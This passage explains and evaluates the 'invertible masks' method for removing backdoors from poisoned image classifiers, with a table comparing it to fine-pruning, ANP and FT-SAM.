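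$$m \approx \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a > 0.5 \\ s & \text{if } a < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

and the inverse mask swaps the two cases. If s is near 0, one mask keeps the neuron and the other removes it. If s is near 1, both masks keep it, which is how the method treats neurons that serve both tasks. A value of 0.6 would only weaken the neuron, like the repair in the truck example.

The method uses the inverse mask to remove neurons that matter only for clean images, then searches for image changes that make both this reduced network and the full one misclassify. These changes stand in for the unknown trigger. The method then adjusts the masks so that the pruned network gives the original labels despite the changes.

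The table compares median results over 288 combinations of attack, dataset, network and poisoning rate, with 10 clean images per class. Accuracy loss is relative to the original accuracy, and the recovery gap measures how far true-label recovery falls short. Lower numbers are better in every column. FT-SAM fine-tunes the network without pruning it.

| Method | Accuracy loss | Attack success | Recovery gap |
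|---|---|---|---|
| Invertible masks | 9.8% | 4.7% | 28.5% |
| Fine-pruning | 6.2% | 6.0% | 56.1% |
| ANP | 0.0% | 25.2% | 58.5% |
| FT-SAM | 3.6% | 4.8% | 33.7% |

Invertible masks restore far more true labels than the other two pruning methods, so pruning doesn't inevitably lead to poor recovery. But they reduce accuracy more, and with only two images per class the loss rises to 17.3%. Dunnett and colleagues call the extra loss marginal, which is hard to accept when ANP's median loss is zero. With 100 images per class, FT-SAM does better than invertible masks on all three measures.
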